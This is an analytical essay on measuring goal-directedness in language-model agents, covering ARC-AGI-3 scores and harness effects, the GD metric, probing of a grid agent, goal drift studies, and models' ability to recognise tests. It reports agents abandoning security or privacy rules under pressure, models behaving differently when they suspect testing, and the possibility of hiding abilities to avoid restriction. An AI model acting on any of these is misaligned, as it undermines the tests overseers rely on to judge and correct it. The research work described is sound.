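His argument is about intelligence and doesn't fully apply to goal-directedness. If goals depend on a system's present organisation, as Nagel held, a robot that needed a million mazes to become good at finding routes may be just as goal-directed as one that learned quickly. But the robot's history still affects what a tester can infer, because the more closely a test resembles the robot's practice, the harder it is to rule out a stored response.

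Nobody can measure how much relevant practice a language model has had. Chollet therefore designed his tests to limit the knowledge a task requires and to make relevant practice unlikely.

### How practice can reach a private test

The first of these tests, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle is unique, and the official scores come from puzzles the organisers keep private. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format.

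The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how models can get round this protection. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same format and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the cycle. After millions of these invented puzzles, the model hasn't seen the private ones, but it has practised on many that closely resemble them. The foundation believes this has happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not developers intended it.

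The reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contains good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours, but it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in the original puzzles. This is not good evidence that the model had practised on millions of ARC puzzles, or that practice had replaced reasoning.

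### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn, the player presses a key, selects a cell or undoes a move, depending on what the game allows. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

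The player gets no explanation of the controls or what counts as winning. A language model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how it should reply. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the choice of a target partly to the agent's "own intrinsic drive". This is an overstatement, because the prompt supplies the general goal. A model that succeeds has worked out what an assigned goal requires, but the games don't test whether it would pursue any goal without being given one.

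The designers tried to require only basic knowledge about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and pictures of familiar things such as keys. Familiar objects can mislead a model, as when the language-model agent sometimes fetched a useless key.

They also checked how different the games were from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each needed a 200-line program would be too similar if a single 200-line program could solve both. This test measures how similar the games are to each other, but not how similar they are to a model's training data.

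There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so that practice on the public games will help less.

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, while one that finishes all five in twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. A tester interested in whether a system can reach a goal at all would probably rank the second AI higher.

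Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set.

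### From half a per cent to a perfect score

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.50 per cent according to ARC Prize's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's scores at each reasoning setting.

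| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The adapter, which uses features the model's developer designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. Astra's score with the standard harness is 62.7 per cent.

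OpenAI had already tested the effect of memory on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible. With the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work the game out again each time. In long games, it also lost the record of its oldest moves.

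These settings contain no information about the games, so they can't have given the model a strategy. They let it use what it had already discovered. The low scores were partly a capability confound, because a system that can't remember a failed attempt will struggle to correct its course, whatever it is trying to do. But memory isn't the whole explanation, since scores on the same standard harness rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra.

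A harness can also contain people's knowledge of particular games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0 per cent either way. The foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, which is an inflexible method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100 per cent on the same games for Tycho, a specialised harness that builds and tests a model of each game's rules. Tycho's method is much closer to real adaptation, but a tester can't tell from a score on public games how much the designers' knowledge of those games helped.

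The flexibility in these tests therefore came from the human players in the replay harness, and from the model and its memory working together in Astra's runs with the adapter (whether both are parts of the agent is a separate question). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends a common set-up without provider-specific settings because it allows fair comparisons. That is a good reason to keep the standard harness, but a developer who wants to know how a product will behave should test it with the memory it will have in use. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately.

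Several newer models also score above 97 per cent. The results list gives 97.46 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in October and, in November, 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for GPT-6.2. The list doesn't show which harness was used for each score. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the run with the adapter, so the other scores may also come from adapter runs.

Astra's play is hard to explain as blind search. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and its notes recorded rules, positions and plans in shorthand. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because developers have been able to study sample games since a preview in July 2025 and outsiders can't check the models' training data. Success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. Another model on the list, Inkling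 2 Small, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Heavy practice on the older puzzles could explain the gap, but so could the games' added demand for exploration and memory.

### Private, generated and altered tasks

A model can't memorise the answers to a test that stays private. But to test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games through the developer's service, which creates a small risk of leaks. Outside researchers also can't check how different the private games are from the public ones. And as the older puzzles showed, a model can practise on similar puzzles even when the test itself is secret.

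Testers can be more certain that a model hasn't seen the exact task before if a program generates it. For example, the program can draw a new maze after the model's training has ended. But it draws every maze by the same rules, and a developer who has those rules, or can imitate them, can train a model on millions of such mazes. The foundation had people design its games individually, and found that inventing them was often harder than programming them.

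A recent release date does not guarantee that a task is new to the system. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data may include a great deal about the original.

A tester can avoid assuming that the model is new to a task by choosing one it already does well and changing one rule. If the model keeps following the old rule, it was relying on memory. The altered task should be no harder for a beginner than the original, because otherwise a drop in performance might show only that the task had become more difficult. Swapping the commands for "up" and "down" in the grid meets this condition, since a beginner has to learn the controls either way. Success is less conclusive than failure, because a developer can also train a model on altered versions.

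### A change in the middle of a session

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting a system settle into a routine during the test and then changing the conditions, because the tester then has a record of the experience that produced the routine. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used this approach with language-model agents. It follows the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people learn a rule for sorting cards by trial and error and the experimenter then changes the rule without warning.

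Ye's agents worked through up to 90 requests to schedule meetings. They had three groups of five tools for finding a free time, and the groups differed only in their tools' names and descriptions. Only one group worked at a time, and tools in the other two reported failure without explanation. Group A worked first, then group B from turn 16. After turn 40, Ye continued each saved session in three ways. B kept working in the control, A worked again in the second version, and C worked for the first time in the third. All three versions shared the same history, so any consistent difference between them must come from the change in which group worked.

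A model may have learned from its training data to switch after a failure. This doesn't invalidate the test, because that data could not have included which group would work at turn 41. The model would still have to detect the failures and find the new group.

Four models each completed 16 sessions. A request counted as completed if the agent called at least one working tool for finding a time, used the necessary supporting tools and avoided forbidden actions, such as sending an email without permission. The table gives the completion rates for the 25 turns after the sessions split.

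| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it needed tools that hadn't worked earlier in the session. To check that this wasn't due to the descriptions of group C, Ye swapped the groups' roles in four further sessions with GPT-5.5. The newly working group still received the smallest share of calls.

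A high completion rate doesn't prove that an agent adapted. GPT-5.5 often called two or three groups in the same turn, so it could complete a request without identifying which group worked. Ye also measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each shift and multiplied these shares to get a "set-shifting accuracy". For example, shares of 0.5 and 0.4 give an accuracy of 0.2. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14, even though it completed most requests. But this measure penalises calling spare tools, which is a reasonable precaution when tools may fail without warning. Ye recommends separately reporting completion, use of the working group and the number of groups called.

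DeepSeek V4 Pro more often committed to one group early in a session. In one session, it was still calling two A tools per turn after both shifts. When those tools failed, it used information from its supporting tools to draft an email proposing 1:30 p.m. in Room 2A. In another session, it found the working group and proposed the same time and room. Only the second draft met Ye's criterion for completion, but an agent aiming for a usable draft had little reason to keep searching. This, rather than habit, may explain the repeated calls to the A tools.

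Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had just worked and to switch groups as soon as one failed. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, so their earlier low scores didn't reflect a basic inability to switch. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. Because the instruction gives the best strategy, the higher scores partly measure how well the agents follow instructions. In a handful of sessions, a clearer failure message, with the explanation that the tool was temporarily unavailable, made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek.

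Ye's descriptions of the tools also affected how many groups the agents called. In two other sets of tasks, Ye described the groups either as rival services or as parts of one service. Agents called fewer groups per turn under the rival description in 53 of 64 matched pairs. A tester who tried only one wording could mistake the model's response to that wording for a stable tendency.

The main patterns also appeared in a second harness, with four sessions for each of three models. After each shift to a new group, DeepSeek left out the working group in about three quarters of turns, and it recovered only when A worked again. Changing the harness may have mattered less here than in ARC-AGI-3 because the agents in the original harness already had their full history. The study is small, its tools are simulated, and its models are weaker than those with nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores (GPT-5.5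 scored 0.4 per cent there). It is unclear whether Astra or its successors would switch tools more reliably.

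## Do language-model agents use their abilities for the goal they are given?

The capability confound makes it hard to tell an agent that lacks an ability from one that doesn't use it. Suppose a tester asks two agents for the tallest tower they can make, and each builds one 16.5 centimetres high. One is bad at judging which blocks are tall and could not have done better, while the other judges heights well but took only a quick look. A score based on the towers alone would rate them the same. MEG has the same problem, because mistakes can lower it whatever their cause.

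### Comparing an agent with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model does with what it could have done. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is narrower than the usual sense, since it concerns only goals that somebody assigns. Their score is:

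GD = (A − R) / (F − R)

A is the model's average result, R is the average result of random actions, and F is the result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities.

Suppose that, with one set of blocks, random choices build a tower of 15 centimetres on average, a model using its full ability would build one of 18, and the model actually builds one of 16.5. It gained 1.5 of a possible 3 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.5. If a weaker model also builds 16.5 centimetres but could not have built higher, its GD is 1. A score below 0 means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated its abilities.

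The tester can't observe F directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. To build the tallest two-block tower, for example, a model has to estimate the height of each block, so they first test it on that alone and record its errors. They then simulate building the tower with those errors. Each run adds a recorded error to each block's true height, picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights, and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 runs is the estimate of F.

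### Blocks and noisy measurements

The blocks are simulated, and each is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement a model takes returns the true height plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of that height. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 0.8 centimetres for one measurement, 0.4 for the average of four and 0.2 for the average of sixteen. The instructions mention the noise and allow unlimited measurements.

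Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
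| Plan and execute | Choose the two towers and also build them, move by move | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaced 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones, so the model had to detect when a block had gone to the wrong place and correct the error. The environment also added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to 20 per cent of its status updates.

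Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds for each task and part. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the information-gathering and combined tasks was small enough that it may have been due to chance.

The clearest sign of unused ability was the number of measurements the models took. Every model took significantly fewer per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

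A model can score high on goal-directedness (GD) without doing the task perfectly. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task. They did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their GD was lower.

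Long inputs can also make language models less accurate, which might explain why they did worse on the larger tasks. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the worse results, although it seems to have affected Gemini 1.5 Flash.

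### A falling tower and a word of encouragement

Two further tests didn't require an estimate of ability. In one, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. The other counted how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Each extra measurement helps less than the one before, so the count shows how long the model keeps measuring as the benefit shrinks.

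The models ranked in roughly the same order on these tests as on the four main tasks, apart from some of the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is to some extent a property of the model and not only of the task. The evidence is limited, since all the tests involved blocks. Counting repetitions is also a risky way to measure effort, because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop asking for the same measurement. Everitt and colleagues therefore used the median count, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish habit from deliberate persistence with this test.

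On the information-gathering task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its estimated full ability.

### What the score takes for granted

An accurate GD depends on an accurate estimate of F. If a model also makes little effort on the separate parts, the tester will underestimate its abilities, and its GD will be too high. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this, but it can't show that the models did their best on the short tasks.

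The opposite error arises if a model has every separate ability but doesn't see how to combine them, so that it gets a low GD because it can't plan. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

Small errors in F change the GD score most when ability adds little to performance. With five blocks, a perfect two-block tower is 17.5 centimetres high on average, 2.5 centimetres more than a random one. With three blocks, the difference is only 1.25 centimetres. Suppose full ability would produce a perfect tower, a model's true GD is 0.6, and the tester sets F 0.25 centimetres too low. The measured GD would be 0.67 with five blocks and 0.75 with three.

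Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare except with the smaller models. Excluding them may have made those models look more goal-directed than they were, since a model that strays from its task is failing to use its abilities.

Finally, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, and such a model might stop measuring early even though the task doesn't penalize extra measurements. Its low GD would then reflect a conflict between that training and the goal in the prompt. Someone who only wants precise towers can ignore the cause, but a safety researcher needs to know whether the agent has weak aims or different ones.

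Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Their results therefore show that a model can fail to use its abilities fully, but provide little evidence of how large this shortfall is in current agents.

### An agent in a grid

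*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, takes a different approach to the capability confound. An agent that takes a wrong turn may be ignoring its goal, or its representation of the goal's location may be wrong. Arghal and colleagues tried to read that representation from the network's internal activity and check whether the turn was consistent with it.

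The GPT-OSS-20B agent moved one square at a time and could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with a single route between any two points. The agent made more mistakes as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. It always chose a best move in open grids, but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes.

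Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's success or accuracy (p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95). A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change has no effect, so these results give no reason to think that the agent depended on a particular layout.

These results don't prove, however, that the agent did equally well in both versions. A small real difference can easily produce a p-value of 0.18. To show equivalence, a tester would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter (say, two percentage points of accuracy) and show that the data rule out anything larger. The test also compares averages, so it could miss an agent that did better on some rotated grids and worse on others. And 50 of the 300 pairs were open grids, where an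 agent that makes no mistakes can't reveal a preference for one orientation. Still, the estimated effects were all small, so a large overall difference is unlikely.

The results were less clear in the experiments with keys, where the agent picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. These detours must have been short, because 97.2 per cent of its moves in those grids were still best moves.

In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as a bias towards keys. They do not report how often the agent took the same route with no key there, which they would need to support this interpretation. They report only that the paths with and without the key overlapped by about two thirds. Since the agent's choices were partly random, its paths would have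 varied somewhat even if the key had no effect.

### Reading a map from the network's activity

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activity just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a probe to predict, from this record and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a map.

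The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and up to 75.7 per cent in 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe got only 39.1 per cent right. The maps were blurred. The probe recovered the walls poorly and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best single guess of the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

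Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. Suppose the goal is to the right of the agent, but the map puts it to the left. Moving left is then wrong in the true grid but correct according to the map.

| Grid size | Moves right in the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
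| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average across the five sizes, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were right according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

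This is a promising way to address the capability confound, but the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the figure suggests. If the agent acted on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but in every row it does slightly or clearly worse. In the smallest grids, about 1.3 per cent of all moves fitted only the map, while about 8.6 per cent fitted only the true grid. In the largest, the two shares were about equal, at 13 per cent. Some wrong moves would also have matched a faulty map by luck, since there are only four directions and often two are equally good. The share of wrong moves that matched the map was lowest (37.4 per cent) in the mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes and where a correct move is hardest to make by accident.

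Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to their method, which reduces a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely positions instead, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as right, so some of this improvement would occur even if the extra positions had no effect on the agent's moves.

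### Changing the activity

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the agent used the information. They copied activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different position, and inserted it into the current run. If the agent was acting on the position carried by that activity, its move should have changed to suit the other grid.

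Replacing the activity in one of the network's layers never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers at once always changed the move, but only at the part of the text that showed the grid or immediately before the answer. In a control, copying activity between grids that called for the same move left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so the procedure itself doesn't seem to disrupt the agent.

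Arghal and colleagues infer that information about the grid is spread over many layers. They may well be right, but replacing all the activity produced by the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the agent a different grid, so a change in its move is unsurprising. The experiments therefore don't establish that the decoded map guided the agent's moves, a question Arghal and colleagues leave open.

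They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activity at the start of a run. The best version got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the agent reasoned and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Activity from before reasoning was more informative about the first five moves together, but the decoder still got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because real paths often continue in the same direction for several steps and a decoder can learn this without reading any plan. The maps also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to shift the readable information from the layout of the grid to the next move.

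These results all come from one fairly small model set to low reasoning effort. Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use grids with hidden squares, but the agent kept retracing its steps and heading for dead ends it had already seen. A much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, did the same, even with a full record of its earlier moves. The researchers dropped these grids because they could not tell whether the agent lacked ability or goal-directedness. More recent models can evidently explore better, given their scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

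### Holding a goal over a long run

An agent that uses its abilities well for ten moves may still depart from its original objective over several hours of work, a tendency called goal drift. In their *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to tell each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund. Each stock served only one of these goals.

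Each run's drift was measured against a baseline run in which nothing pushed the agent away from its goal. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its drift was 0.2. The comparison partly separates drift from lack of ability, because an agent that can't use the trading tools will do badly in both runs.

In some tests, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful competitors. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's one and only goal.

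In other tests, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later, then notice that it had reached a financial target and return to its main goal. Most agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. The agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they failed to stop buying new ones of the same kind.

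An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did before, so a low drift score may reflect habit rather than flexibility. Returning to an earlier goal requires the agent to break with its recent pattern. To test this explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies, as expected if the agent copied whatever pattern it found. A single block of filler of the same length had much less effect. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

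A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then gave each model a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, along with the full record of GPT-4o mini's decisions. They measured drift by the current state of the fund, so an agent could bring its score back to zero. If 70 per cent of the money was in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones, drift was 0.3.

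This is close to a direct test of persistence, because the agent starts off course and has to return. Many models that had kept to the goal on their own failed this test. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did.

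Some of this apparent drift may come from misunderstanding the task. GPT-5-mini often kept the wrong stocks until the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, had to serve the goal. It then recovered consistently. An agent that invests new money correctly but leaves the old holdings alone may have interpreted the goal as applying only to the new money.

The results also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent sorted an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first, whatever their condition. In this simulation, most of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

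### Drift towards another goal

An agent that abandons its assigned goal may be following another one. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One such rule might be to skip a security check to save time. Comments in the code then gave reasons to do the opposite.

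When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often under this pressure, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, it rarely broke it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule that put the usefulness of data above privacy much more readily than one that put privacy first. Grok Code Fast 1 tended to drift the other way, away from privacy.

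If these agents had just forgotten their instructions, they should have drifted about equally in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that training had given them preferences of their own, which the comments activated. Some of the comments also looked like new orders. One announced that external auditors had found a critical breach and that sharing raw user data was banned immediately. A conscientious employee might well have checked with a manager after reading that, and might have obeyed the ban.

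Capability is a confound here too. Some agents broke a rule that told them to write passwords directly into the code, even without comments opposing the rule. A second language model checked these cases for signs of deliberate violation and generally found none, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents broke the rule unintentionally.

### When an agent recognises a test

All these studies assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can distinguish tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

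The result, called AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger models in several openly available families detect tests better.

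Models may rely partly on superficial clues to tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues found that models of every family judged sessions produced by Claude models to be more like real use than sessions produced by GPT or Gemini models. The model that had produced a session accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores for real sessions, although it should have made no difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7, but a probe may pick up any regular difference between the two sets, such as topic or layout.

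Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show that a model would think about being tested unprompted. Other researchers have seen models do this. Li and colleagues cite a report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of certain runs, and Menon and colleagues found similar remarks in some of their transcripts. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing the internal activity linked to recognizing a test altered how models behaved in safety tests.

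How much this distorts a score depends on how well the agent distinguishes tests from real use and how much its behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 when it takes a situation for a test and 0.5 when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 30 per cent of real situations for tests, it will average 0.82 in tests and 0.62 in use. The gap of 0.2 is the difference in recognition (0.8 − 0.3) multiplied by the difference in behaviour (0.9 − 0.5). *EvalDetectBench* provides evidence only about recognition, which doesn't distort scores if the agent behaves the same in tests and in use.

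An agent might also make less effort in a test because it can tell that the blocks aren't real, or hide an ability that could lead its developers to restrict it. GD might not reveal this, because if the agent holds back equally on the separate parts and on the full task, F falls along with A and the score may stay close to 1. In the drift studies, an agent might resist the stakeholders' emails because it guesses that someone is testing its loyalty to the prompt. Menon and colleagues suggest that agents that suspect a test might instead follow the most recent request to show that they are adaptable.

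A tester can check whether an agent behaves differently when a task looks like a test by running the same task in two versions, one that looks like an exercise and one that looks like ordinary work. A large difference in scores would show that a score from one version doesn't apply to the other. If there is no difference, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

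## What does flexible behaviour show about the inside of a system?

A behavioural test covers only the conditions tested, and an agent may act differently elsewhere, for instance when nothing suggests it is being tested. If success across enough varied conditions required a particular internal structure, testers could infer that structure from the success and use it to predict how the system will behave in untested conditions. Several theorems from mathematics and AI research seem to support this inference.

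### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. In 1970, Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", anyone who saw a device hold an outcome steady could conclude that the device represented its surroundings.

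"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves much less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest regulator that keeps variation in the outcome to a minimum always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and they called this function a model.

For example, a greenhouse heater might run on high when the air is cold, on low when it is cool, and not at all when it is warm. This list of responses is a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, although nobody could use it to predict how warm the greenhouse will be in an hour. Even a response that never changes can count as a model. If a wine cellar stays at the right temperature in any weather as long as its vent is shut, the best regulator never opens the vent, so a vent nailed shut would count as a model of the weather.

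*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) both object that the function may be trivial in this way. Both papers prove their own theorems, which start from stronger evidence than one job done well.

### Coping with changed conditions

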